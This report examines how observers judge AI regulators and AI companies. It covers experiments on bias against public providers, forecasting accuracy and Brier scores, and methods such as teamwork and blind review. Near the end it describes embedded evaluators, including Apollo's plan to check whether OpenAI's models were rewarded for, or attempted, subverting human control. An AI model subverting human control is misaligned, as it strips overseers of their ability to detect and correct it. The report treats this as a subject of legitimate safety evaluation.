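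The full data cover 554 adults and 638 students, including people who read that a charity ran the hospital. On every measure, average ratings of the public and private hospitals differed by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. A penalty of about a fifth of a standard deviation could still go undetected in samples of this size. About 43% of the students could not correctly say afterwards what kind of hospital they had read about, but excluding them barely changed the results.

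The results may differ between the two countries because their hospitals are owned differently. Public bodies own 97% of hospital beds in Denmark, so "private" may have suggested a small, select clinic. In the United States, nonprofit organisations run most hospitals, and public and for-profit ones each account for about a fifth. A lower rating for a public hospital is also not necessarily a mistake. If private hospitals in a country were more efficient, students who knew nothing else about a hospital would be right to expect more from a private one. To show bias, researchers would have to compare the students' expectations with how the two kinds of hospital perform.

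### Failure brings out the prejudice

Participants in the hospital experiments read only good or neutral information. *Are Citizens More Negative About Failing Service Delivery by Public Than Private* (van den Bekerom, van der Voet and Christensen, 2020) also included bad information. A representative sample of 2,623 Dutch citizens read about public transport, an ambulance service or an organisation that maintains public order. The description identified the provider as public or private and presented its performance as good, neutral or bad, which made 18 versions with about 146 readers each.

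Labelling a provider as public had no general effect on ratings by itself. But failure lowered ratings more for public providers than for private ones, mainly among people who already preferred private services. In public transport, people judged a failing public operator more harshly whether they preferred public or private services.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to support what they already believe. In 2019, Hvidman found a similar pattern in two experiments on representative samples of Danes. Participants tended to see public organisations as less effective but fairer, and one group of citizens held most of the negative views. Brogaard, Madsen and Petersen (2024) ran two more national experiments, with 3,018 and 3,020 people, on nursing homes and rubbish collection. Again, people's preference for public or private provision affected how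 they interpreted information about performance.

The evidence for a more universal prejudice is weaker. John Marvel argued that people unconsciously associate public bodies with inefficiency. According to *Unconscious Bias in Citizens' Evaluations of Public Sector Performance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, researchers who repeated his work in China reported that his main findings held up, but the catalogue classes the outcome as mixed.

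These experiments dealt with services, while AI regulators mostly test products, write rules and punish companies. If the results carry over, people who favour self-regulation will blame a government institute for missing a dangerous model more harshly than they blame a private tester for the same mistake. Such biased judgments would look like noise across the whole public, but they would err in the same direction within a group that has similar politics, such as a panel of technology investors.

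Rules and procedures may harm a regulator's reputation less than its critics expect. Van den Bekerom and van der Voet asked 422 Dutch students of public administration to rate an invented organisation that helped citizens deal with government. The description labelled it public, private or neither, and some versions described fixed written procedures while others described informal teamwork. The public label did not by itself lower ratings, and fixed procedures made a public organisation seem fairer and more responsive. However, students who chose to study public administration probably think better of it than most people do, and their answers to the responsiveness questions were not very consistent.

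Regulators may find it easier to lose a good reputation than to gain one. In the large Dutch experiment, bad news lowered ratings a great deal, while roughly equal good news did not raise them. The American hospitals gained no general credit for favourable evaluations. Private organisations face this problem too, but regulators produce unusually little good news. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers the same evaluation of an AI model, attributing it to either a government institute or a private testing group, and later revealing whether the evaluation had missed something.

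### Why a regulator's record is hard to read

A regulator's greatest successes are harms that do not happen. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its American distributor supplied better evidence that it was safe. The company complained that she was holding it up. By the end of 1961, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Her success is famous because other countries had approved the drug, so people could see what would have happened if she had too. When every country makes the same decision about an AI model, there is no such comparison.

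An observer who had only accident counts to go on would need many years to recognise a good regulator. Suppose that serious AI accidents would happen independently, twice a year on average, without regulation, and that a good regulator halves the rate while a useless one changes nothing. An observer who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees a year with one accident, should raise the probability that the regulator is good only to 58%. Seven such years would raise it to about 90%, but by then the public would remember seven accidents. If more capable models had meanwhile doubled the accident rate expected without regulation, accidents would be as frequent under a good regulator as they were before it started.

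The harm from too much caution is just as hard to see. Nobody can identify the patients a delayed medical AI system would have saved. Hidden results can therefore make regulators look either worse or better than they are.

Legal limits can also make a regulator look incompetent. California's attorney general, for example, cannot exceed the $1 million maximum fine that legislators set for breaking the state's AI law, even if that amount seems too low. An agency's legal powers are part of its capability, so an analyst should find out what the law allowed it to do and what information it could demand before judging how well it acted.

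Investigators also have good reasons to stay quiet while they build a case. California served its subpoena on OpenAI about seven weeks before it sued. During those weeks, outsiders could not easily tell a serious investigation from one that would end without action.

Observers often make these problems worse by treating several institutions as one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them easier to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on transparency. Someone who said in 2024 that California was unwilling to regulate AI would have mistaken the governor's objection to one bill for the position of the whole state government.

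The federal government was also divided, with the House, the Senate and the president taking different positions on state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

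### Expecting too much or too little regulation

Outcomes alone cannot show whether observers misjudged these institutions. Even if there were a dated forecast for each decision in the table, three decisions would be far too few to tell.

| Question | Result | Effect on AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Would SB 1047 become law? | No, vetoed in September 2024 | Less |
| Would the 2025 budget law block state AI laws? | No, the Senate removed the ban in July 2025 | More |
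| Would SB 53 become law? | Yes, signed in September 2025 | More |

A forecaster who gave a 70% chance each time to the result that meant more regulation would have a Brier score of 0.22, and one who gave it 30% would have a score of 0.36, so the first looks better. If we count only the two California bills, both score 0.29. Whether the first forecaster seems to have understood politicians better therefore depends entirely on whether we include the Senate's vote.

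It is also unclear what counts as expecting "too much action". Someone who thought Congress would block state AI laws in July 2025 expected too much action from Congress but too little regulation of AI companies. An analyst measuring the signed error has to choose one meaning in advance and keep to it.

Famous bills are also a poor guide to ordinary ones. American state legislators introduced roughly a thousand AI bills in 2025 and enacted about a hundred measures. A forecaster who knew only this rate could have given every bill a 10% chance and achieved a Brier score of about 0.09. Experts would have to beat that score to show they understood legislatures. A study of their forecasts would have to include the many bills that died without attracting attention.

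Whether a forecast of enforcement proves right depends just as much on its wording. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers, a cynic might have predicted that California would never take the company to court. The state's lawsuit in November would have disproved that prediction, but not a narrower one that the state would not sue over the tiers. The first prediction underrated California's willingness to confront a large company, while the second was about which case its lawyers would choose to bring.

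## How can these judgements be scored against outcomes, and what improves them?

To score the opinion that an AI company is reckless, the person who holds it has to turn it into predictions that could fail and write them down before the events. Otherwise, they can keep the opinion whatever happens, by saying that the company had no choice if it pauses its training, or that it was lucky if a year passes without an accident.

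### From a verdict to a set of questions

The analyst first has to define "reckless", for example as taking serious risks with other people's safety that a careful company with the same knowledge would avoid. Under that definition, the most useful questions are about acts that reckless and careful companies would do at different rates, including acts that would count in the company's favour.

An analyst could forecast whether two pieces of outside work on OpenAI will be finished in the first half of 2027. The first is a check of the company's fixes to its safeguards, which METR and Redwood Research had not verified at the end of 2026. The second is a pair of reports on the company that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, plans to publish, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

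| Will this happen between 1 January and 30 June 2027? | What settles it | A yes suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a flagship model without publishing a risk tier for cyber offence | The system card and OpenAI's website on release day; void if there is no release | Recklessness |
| An OpenAI agent enters another organisation's systems without permission | Confirmation from OpenAI or the other organisation by 31 July | Recklessness |
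| OpenAI drops its promise to publish details of its risk assessments | The text of its framework on 30 June | Recklessness |
| METR or Redwood Research confirms that the fixes work | A public report by either group | Care |
| Apollo publishes both reports | Apollo's website on 30 June | Care |
| OpenAI postpones an announced release for safety reasons, with no publicly known incident in the previous 60 days | OpenAI's announcement and a news search | Care |

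Terms such as "flagship model" still need definitions. That one could mean whichever model OpenAI's website describes as its most capable on release day. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should settle disputes. The analyst also has to consider who controls the outcome, because Apollo might publish late for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

Professional analysts often make forecasts that are too vague to score clearly. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports by Canadian government analysts on the Middle East and Africa. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which is fairly easy to check. Another gave a 90% chance that distrust would stop a "relationship of convenience" from becoming a stronger alliance, but two people could watch the same events and disagree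 about whether that had happened. About a fifth of the forecasts with a numerical probability had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was too imprecise.

A list made up only of bad acts would also distort the results, because people tend to overrate the probability of whatever a question describes. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found this tendency among national security officials. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should sum to 100%. Across 280 pairs of opposite questions, the mean sum was 110%, and the sum exceeded 100% for 244 of the pairs.

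The estimates for each version were therefore about five points too high on average. An analyst who answers 40 questions about misconduct may seem to distrust a company partly for this reason. Giving half of the forecasters the opposite version of each question ("Will OpenAI publish a cyber tier with its next flagship model?") would distinguish a tendency to say yes from a tendency to think badly of OpenAI.

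### Asking what a company would do

Testing a claim about intentions often requires a conditional question. For example, if a rival's model overtakes Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's index by 30 June 2027, will Anthropic, within the following 60 days, abandon its 14-day wait before using new models for research? If no rival overtakes Anthropic by then, the question is void and nobody gets a score.

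Most conditional questions go unscored because their conditions are never met. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, an analyst who wants 40 scores will have to write about 400 questions. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts out of their study, although these made up 15% of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. The conditions that matter most, such as a company gaining a decisive lead over all its rivals, are also among the least likely to arise in any given year. A company can also remove the condition, as Anthropic did when it dropped the ASL-4 standards on which Habryka's prediction market depended.

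Analysts can partly avoid this problem by choosing conditions that arise often, such as a rival's new release, and by forecasting what will happen both if the condition occurs and if it doesn't. One analyst, who blames competition, might say there is a 40% chance that Anthropic will abandon the wait if a rival overtakes it and a 10% chance if none does. Another, who thinks competition is an excuse, might say 25% either way. One of each analyst's two forecasts will always count. If a rival overtakes Anthropic and it abandons the wait, the first analyst's squared error is 0.36 and the second's is 0.56. If no rival does and Anthropic keeps the wait, the errors are 0.01 and 0.06.

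One such result proves little, but a few dozen from several companies could show which analyst understands the companies better. Even then, the results would not prove that competition caused a company to abandon its promise. The company may already have been in trouble, which could have both allowed a rival to overtake it and led it to abandon the promise.

### The three parts of a Brier score

A Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, an analyst can group the forecasts by their stated probability and split the score into three parts:

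Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n × (f − g)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ n × (g − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

N is the total number of forecasts, and b is the overall share of events that happened. For each group, n is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability and g is the share of events that happened. The sums run over the groups. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the shares of events that happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is greatest when half of them happen.

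Suppose an analyst answers 40 questions about bad conduct, with the following results.

| Stated probability | Questions | Bad conduct occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 14 times (70%) |
| 50% | 20 | 6 times (30%) |

Bad conduct occurred in 20 of the 40 cases, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In both groups, the rate of bad conduct was 20 points below the stated probability, so the calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. Each group's rate was also 20 points away from the overall rate of 50%, so resolution is 0.04 as well. The Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, the same as the analyst would have scored by saying 50% every time. The analyst could tell the riskier cases from the safer ones, but overestimated the risk by enough to cancel the benefit to the score. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast would have improved the score to 0.21.

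Suppose another analyst gives 90% to the first group and 10% to the second. The three parts, and the score, are the same as before. But this analyst's average forecast is 50%, which is correct, so the analyst does not lean towards suspicion. The fault is overconfidence, with forecasts too far from 50% in both directions. Moving each forecast towards 50% would correct this, but subtracting 20 points from every forecast would not. Most research on expert forecasters has measured overconfidence, which does not show whether they think too well or too badly of anyone.

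### Testing for a lean

The first analyst's forecasts averaged 70%, while bad conduct occurred 50% of the time. To judge whether the 20-point lean could be bad luck, we can calculate the standard error, which is how far the observed rate would typically stray from the true one by chance:

standard error = √(b × (1 − b) / N) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079

The lean is about two and a half times the standard error of 8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 80.

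This calculation assumes that the 40 outcomes are independent. In practice, a single hack could lead to a lawsuit, a pause in training, a delayed release and several resignations, settling many questions at once. If such shared shocks leave only ten independent cases, the standard error rises to √(0.25 / 10), or about 16 points. Chance would then produce a gap of at least 20 points about one time in five, so the lean might still exist but is no longer established. A range of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 52 points too suspicious to 12 points too trusting.

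It takes surprisingly little correlation to do this. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then:

number of independent cases = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the outcomes of 40 questions about one company have an average correlation of just 0.077, they provide only as much information as ten independent questions. At the same correlation, 400 questions would be equivalent to only about 13. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, found an average correlation of 0.12 between people's forecasts of different events in a tournament with deliberately varied questions about world affairs. Correlation between forecasts is not the same as correlation between outcomes, but questions about a single AI company probably have more in common than questions about Arctic ice and the Syrian civil war.

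Covering more companies and more years would help far more than adding questions about one company. Even then, detecting a 10-percentage-point lean would take about 100 independent cases, because the standard error would have to fall to 5 points. The leading AI developers' conduct since 2023 may not include 100 independent events.

### How accurate experts have been

Nobody seems to have published a large scored set of forecasts about how AI companies behave, so the best evidence comes from politics, security and technology. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, scored forecasts made over many years by 284 experts. As Mandel and Barnes summarise the results, experts did better than undergraduates but were overconfident, and greater expertise did not make them more accurate. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many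 ideas instead of one grand theory. Even their forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes (resolution divided by uncertainty), and statistical models did much better.

The Canadian intelligence analysts did far better than Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the calibration error (0.016) plus the uncertainty (0.240) minus the resolution (0.182). The forecasts therefore explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. The analysts were underconfident: their probabilities were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

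Friedman found the opposite error, overconfidence, when he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries, who made 63,130 estimates. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time. They did know which statements were more likely to be true, but like the suspicious analyst in the example, they lost that advantage because they were poorly calibrated. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online were about equally overconfident.

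Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the contradiction. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions quickly and alone, on subjects they had not chosen. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious, and point out that the analysts were most underconfident on difficult and important subjects. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and may have avoided questions they could not answer, but the follow-up study found no support for the idea that they did well mainly because their topics were easy.

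If the same applies to AI, a minister's offhand remark that a company will certainly break its promise is likely to be overconfident, while a reviewed report that calls a breach "likely" may be too cautious. A correction that helps one group could harm the other. Mandel and Barnes found that they could cut the analysts' typical calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6 by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. They chose the changes after seeing the outcomes, so the gain on new forecasts might be smaller. The same changes would have made Friedman's officials certain of statements that were true only 57% of the time.

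For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. They included subject experts and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Participants underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI, experts gave an average probability of 25% to the results that models later achieved, and superforecasters gave 10%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

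This looks like a large systematic error, but the same improvements in language models raised scores on all four tests, so they are not independent cases. The participants also overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about new inventions. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend.

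An analyst of AI companies should therefore have to beat similar rules, such as predicting that a company will treat its next release as it treated its last. Even a forecaster who beats them may not be a good guide to the distant future. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

### Training and teamwork

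The strongest evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes how the project and four other university-based teams competed for four years to make the best daily forecasts of political and economic events, in tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or no training, and to work alone or in teams. Trainees learned to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Each year the project also picked the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and let them work together.

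Satopää and colleagues used the results to estimate why these methods worked. Their model divides forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. They explain the terms with a forecaster who predicts the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and that variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

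The table shows Brier scores 30 days before the answer was known. The last three columns give the model's estimate of how much each mechanism lowered the score, as a percentage of the first group's score.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
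| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training was meant to reduce bias, but it helped individuals almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Teams improved in all three ways, with less bias, less noise and more information. The comparison with superforecasters is weaker evidence, because the project chose them for their good records rather than at random.

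The model also estimates that removing all noise would cut an ordinary forecaster's Brier score by roughly 50%. Removing all bias would cut it by about 25%, as would supplying all the missing information. These are theoretical limits, so they do not show how much of a real method's improvement came from reducing noise. The model could also mislabel some errors as noise if they follow a pattern it does not include.

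Bias in this study meant expecting too much change. Events that broke with the status quo happened about 19% of the time, and most groups put the chance higher. People who predict that an AI company will suddenly collapse, pause or abandon a policy may make the same mistake. Bias may account for a larger share of the error in judgements of AI companies than it did in the tournament, because observers have stronger feelings about OpenAI than about exchange rates and bond yields.

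Of the project's methods, only teamwork clearly reduced bias. In Kertzer's experiments, by contrast, groups were about as hawkish as individuals. The project had warned its teams about groupthink and told them to challenge each other, which may explain the difference. Critics of an AI company would probably gain little from discussing it only with other critics.

Even very short training can help if people know which error they are making. Friedman showed some of his officials, chosen at random, a chart of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They took two minutes on average to read it, and had a Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution, so the same chart would probably have made the Canadian analysts worse. The trained officials would still have scored better, at 0.25, by always saying 50%.

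Another way to improve accuracy is to combine forecasts after people have made them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää and colleagues) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. However, Mandel (2019) urged some scepticism about claims that the US intelligence community's internal prediction market had beaten its analysts' reports.

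### Comparing rival explanations

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from favouring their first idea. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

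Ignoring the positive ratings can favour an explanation that almost nothing supports. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one explanation, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. The second wins. The method also has no step that makes analysts consider base rates.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had just learned it and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a prisoner belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's size and had 12 clues, such as the languages the prisoner spoke, from which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts who used the method were better at judging which clues were useful, but their probabilities were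 slightly less accurate than the other group's.

The experiment was small, and most of the analysts were new to the job. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, a later paper on how the analysts had worked, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that many of those told to use the method had not followed it fully. Most had counted supporting evidence as well. The experiment is therefore a fair test of teaching analysts the method, but not of the method when applied exactly.

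Two statistical corrections worked much better. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they obeyed the rules of probability, then averaged them across analysts. Together they cut the average error by 61%. Suppose an analyst is asked for the main reason OpenAI left out its risk tiers, and gives 40% to an inability to measure the risks, 50% to poor management and 60% to deliberate concealment. These sum to 150%, which is impossible if only one can be the main reason. One simple correction is to divide each by 1.5, which gives 27%, 33% and 40%.

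Both groups of British analysts tended to give a possibility more weight after it was split into parts. Someone who lists "to avoid bad headlines", "to reassure investors" and "to keep regulators away" as separate motives will probably give more total weight to bad intentions than someone who lists concealment once. Analysts should therefore describe innocent explanations in as much detail as guilty ones.

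### Hiding the company's name

Reviewers who do not know which company they are grading cannot be influenced by its reputation. No published experiment appears to have tested blind scoring on AI companies, but one would be simple to run. Researchers could randomly split reviewers into two groups and give both the same safety framework, telling one group it came from Anthropic and the other that it came from xAI. If the average grades differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would measure the effect of the name. Unlike most tests of bias, this one would not require waiting for an outcome or knowing the correct grade.

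Testing whether a company's name affects its grades, by showing the name to only one of two groups of reviewers, would take more reviewers than existing scorecards have. If individual grades vary by about one grade point, each group needs 32 reviewers before a half-point gap between the groups is twice its standard error. The Future of Life Institute's summer panel had seven people. Removing the name from an ordinary review might also not hide the company, because experts could recognise it from its products or writing style. Researchers could check by asking them to guess which company it is.

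Blind scoring suits documents better than forecasts. A company's record is legitimate evidence of whether it will keep its next promise, and a forecaster who doesn't know the company's name can't use it. For forecasts, it is more useful to have people write down their estimates separately before discussing them. This keeps their errors independent, so averaging can cancel them, and the team can still share information afterwards.

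### Letting outsiders in

Even with better methods, outsiders often can't tell bad luck from carelessness, because they can't find out whether the company knew about the danger. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had started working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged messages, and they generally need special approval to see details of how the models are built. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can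 remove material only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

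OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether models have tried to do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, because each evaluator gets only the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment.

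Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if they are wrong, staff who believe them will tell evaluators less, and the evaluators could form too favourable an impression of the company.

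Access also cannot make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators with good access to a company's records and staff may therefore learn more about its competence and intentions than about how its next model will behave.

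Nobody yet knows how much embedded evaluators improve judgements, but forecasts could help measure this. METR's team inside Anthropic and a group of equally experienced outsiders could answer the same dated questions, and a third party could keep their answers sealed until the outcomes are known. If the insiders' forecasts had higher resolution, their access would have given them useful information. If they were also consistently too optimistic about Anthropic, they might have grown too close to the people they were assessing. The questions should cover events that outsiders would discover anyway, because embedded evaluators will uncover incidents that would once have stayed secret.
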